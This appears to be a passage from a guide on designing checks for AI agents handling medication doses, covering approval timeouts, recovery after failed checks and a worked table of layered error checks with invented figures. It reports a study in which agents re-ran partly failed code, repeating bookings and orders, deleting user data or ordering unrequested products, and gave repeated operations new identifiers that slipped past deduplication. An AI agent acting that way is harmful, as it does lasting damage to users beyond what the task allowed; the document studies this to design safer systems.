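In Shanghai, a doctor who disagreed with a warning could give a reason, which went to a pharmacist if one was online. If the pharmacist didn't answer within 30 seconds, the system issued the prescription. According to Tang and colleagues, 295 of the 1,384 reviews timed out, and the system issued 221 of those prescriptions. If an agent asks for approval of a dose and gets no answer, it should treat the dose as not approved.

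The approval screen should show the scanned order, the calculated dose and the banding table next to the dose awaiting approval. A pharmacist who sees only "198 mg, ready to send" has nothing to compare it with. Pharmacists also have more time for each dose if they see only the ones that need judgement.

### After a check fails

A failed check can leave a job half done. Suppose the delivery company's agent writes a program that books a nurse, orders a $2,000 drug and texts the patient. The booking and the order go through, but the text fails because the phone number is missing a digit. The agent corrects the number and runs the whole program again, which books a second nurse and orders the drug a second time.

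Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied this kind of recovery in AppWorld, a simulated set of shopping, email, payment and other apps. Agents in AppWorld write code that can make several changes at once. In records of 13,988 runs, they found 1,897 pieces of code that had failed after attempting at least one change. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent rewrote the code and made the same changes again.

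They then replayed a sample of 200 cases and compared the apps' databases before the failure, after it and at the end of the run. They confirmed that a change had gone through before the failure in 145 cases, and could judge the outcome in 143 of these. In 30 of the 143, the agent then did something the task didn't allow, and the damage remained at the end of the run. After weighting the sample to match the full set of cases, they estimate that 24.6% of such recoveries did lasting harm (95% interval: 15.6% to 34.4%).

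Of the 30 harmful recoveries, 20 repeated something the agent had already done. Four deleted the user's data, for example by emptying a shopping cart that existed before the task began. In the other six, the agent did something new and wrong, such as ordering a product that nobody had asked for.

Most of the models were old, and only 9 of the 200 cases involved models from 2026. The rate was 29.5% for models from before 2025 and 14.6% for later ones, but most of the later models' cases came from one small model, gpt-oss-20b. Nearly all the confirmed cases were in the shopping app, so the rate could be quite different for patient records.

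The agent should look up the current state before it retries, because an error message may not show which earlier steps worked. In the example, it would find the nurse's booking and the drug order, and send only the text. The software should also limit a retry to the steps that are still missing. Trofimov and Novikov didn't test the lookup, but it addresses the most common harm they found. It wouldn't stop an agent from ordering the wrong product the first time.

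A common way to block repeated requests automatically is to give each operation an identifier and have the receiving system ignore any second request with the same one. In a pilot with 17 cases, this didn't measurably reduce harm, because the model gave the repeated operation a new identifier.

Software could instead compare the contents of each request with earlier ones. In the recorded cases, this comparison would have matched every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. In 30 cases, it would also have matched changes that the task required, such as putting a product back in a cart after emptying it.

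It is simpler to run every possible check before the first change. If the software had checked the length of the phone number before booking the nurse, the agent could have corrected the number without having to undo anything.

### Ten thousand doses

If N is the number of values, e is the initial error rate and each c is the share of remaining errors that a check catches, then

errors left = N × e × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × …

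Suppose the agent copies 10,000 doses from scanned hospital orders and gets 200 of them (2%) wrong. The catch rates and false alarms below are invented, and each false alarm takes a staff member four minutes.

| Check | Share caught | Errors caught | Errors left | False alarms | Staff minutes on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 10% | 20 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Plausible range | 40% | 72 | 108 | 196 | 784 |
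| Recalculation from the patient's record | 75% | 81 | 27 | 98 | 392 |
| Second entry by a different system | 67% | 18 | 9 | 49 | 196 |
| Pharmacist's approval | 33% | 3 | 6 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | | 194 | 6 | 353 | 1,412 |

The checks reduce the error rate from 2% to 0.06%, and staff spend about 23.5 hours on false alarms. The range check accounts for more than half of that time, and nearly three in four of its alerts are false.

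A builder has to measure each check's catch rate on the errors that earlier checks missed. A range check that catches 40% of all errors may catch a much smaller share of the errors left after the format check has removed the obvious ones.

If the second entry came from another run of the same model and caught only a third of the remaining errors, 12 wrong doses would get through instead of 6. If staff overrode real range alerts as often as nurses overrode soft limits, that check would stop about 5 errors instead of 72. The later checks would catch most of the errors it missed, and about 10 would get through.

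The pharmacist spends far more time approving doses than the number of false alarms suggests. At 20 seconds per dose, reviewing all 10,000 doses takes about 56 hours and finds three errors. Reviewing only the 2,000 doses where a mistake would do the most harm would take about 11 hours.
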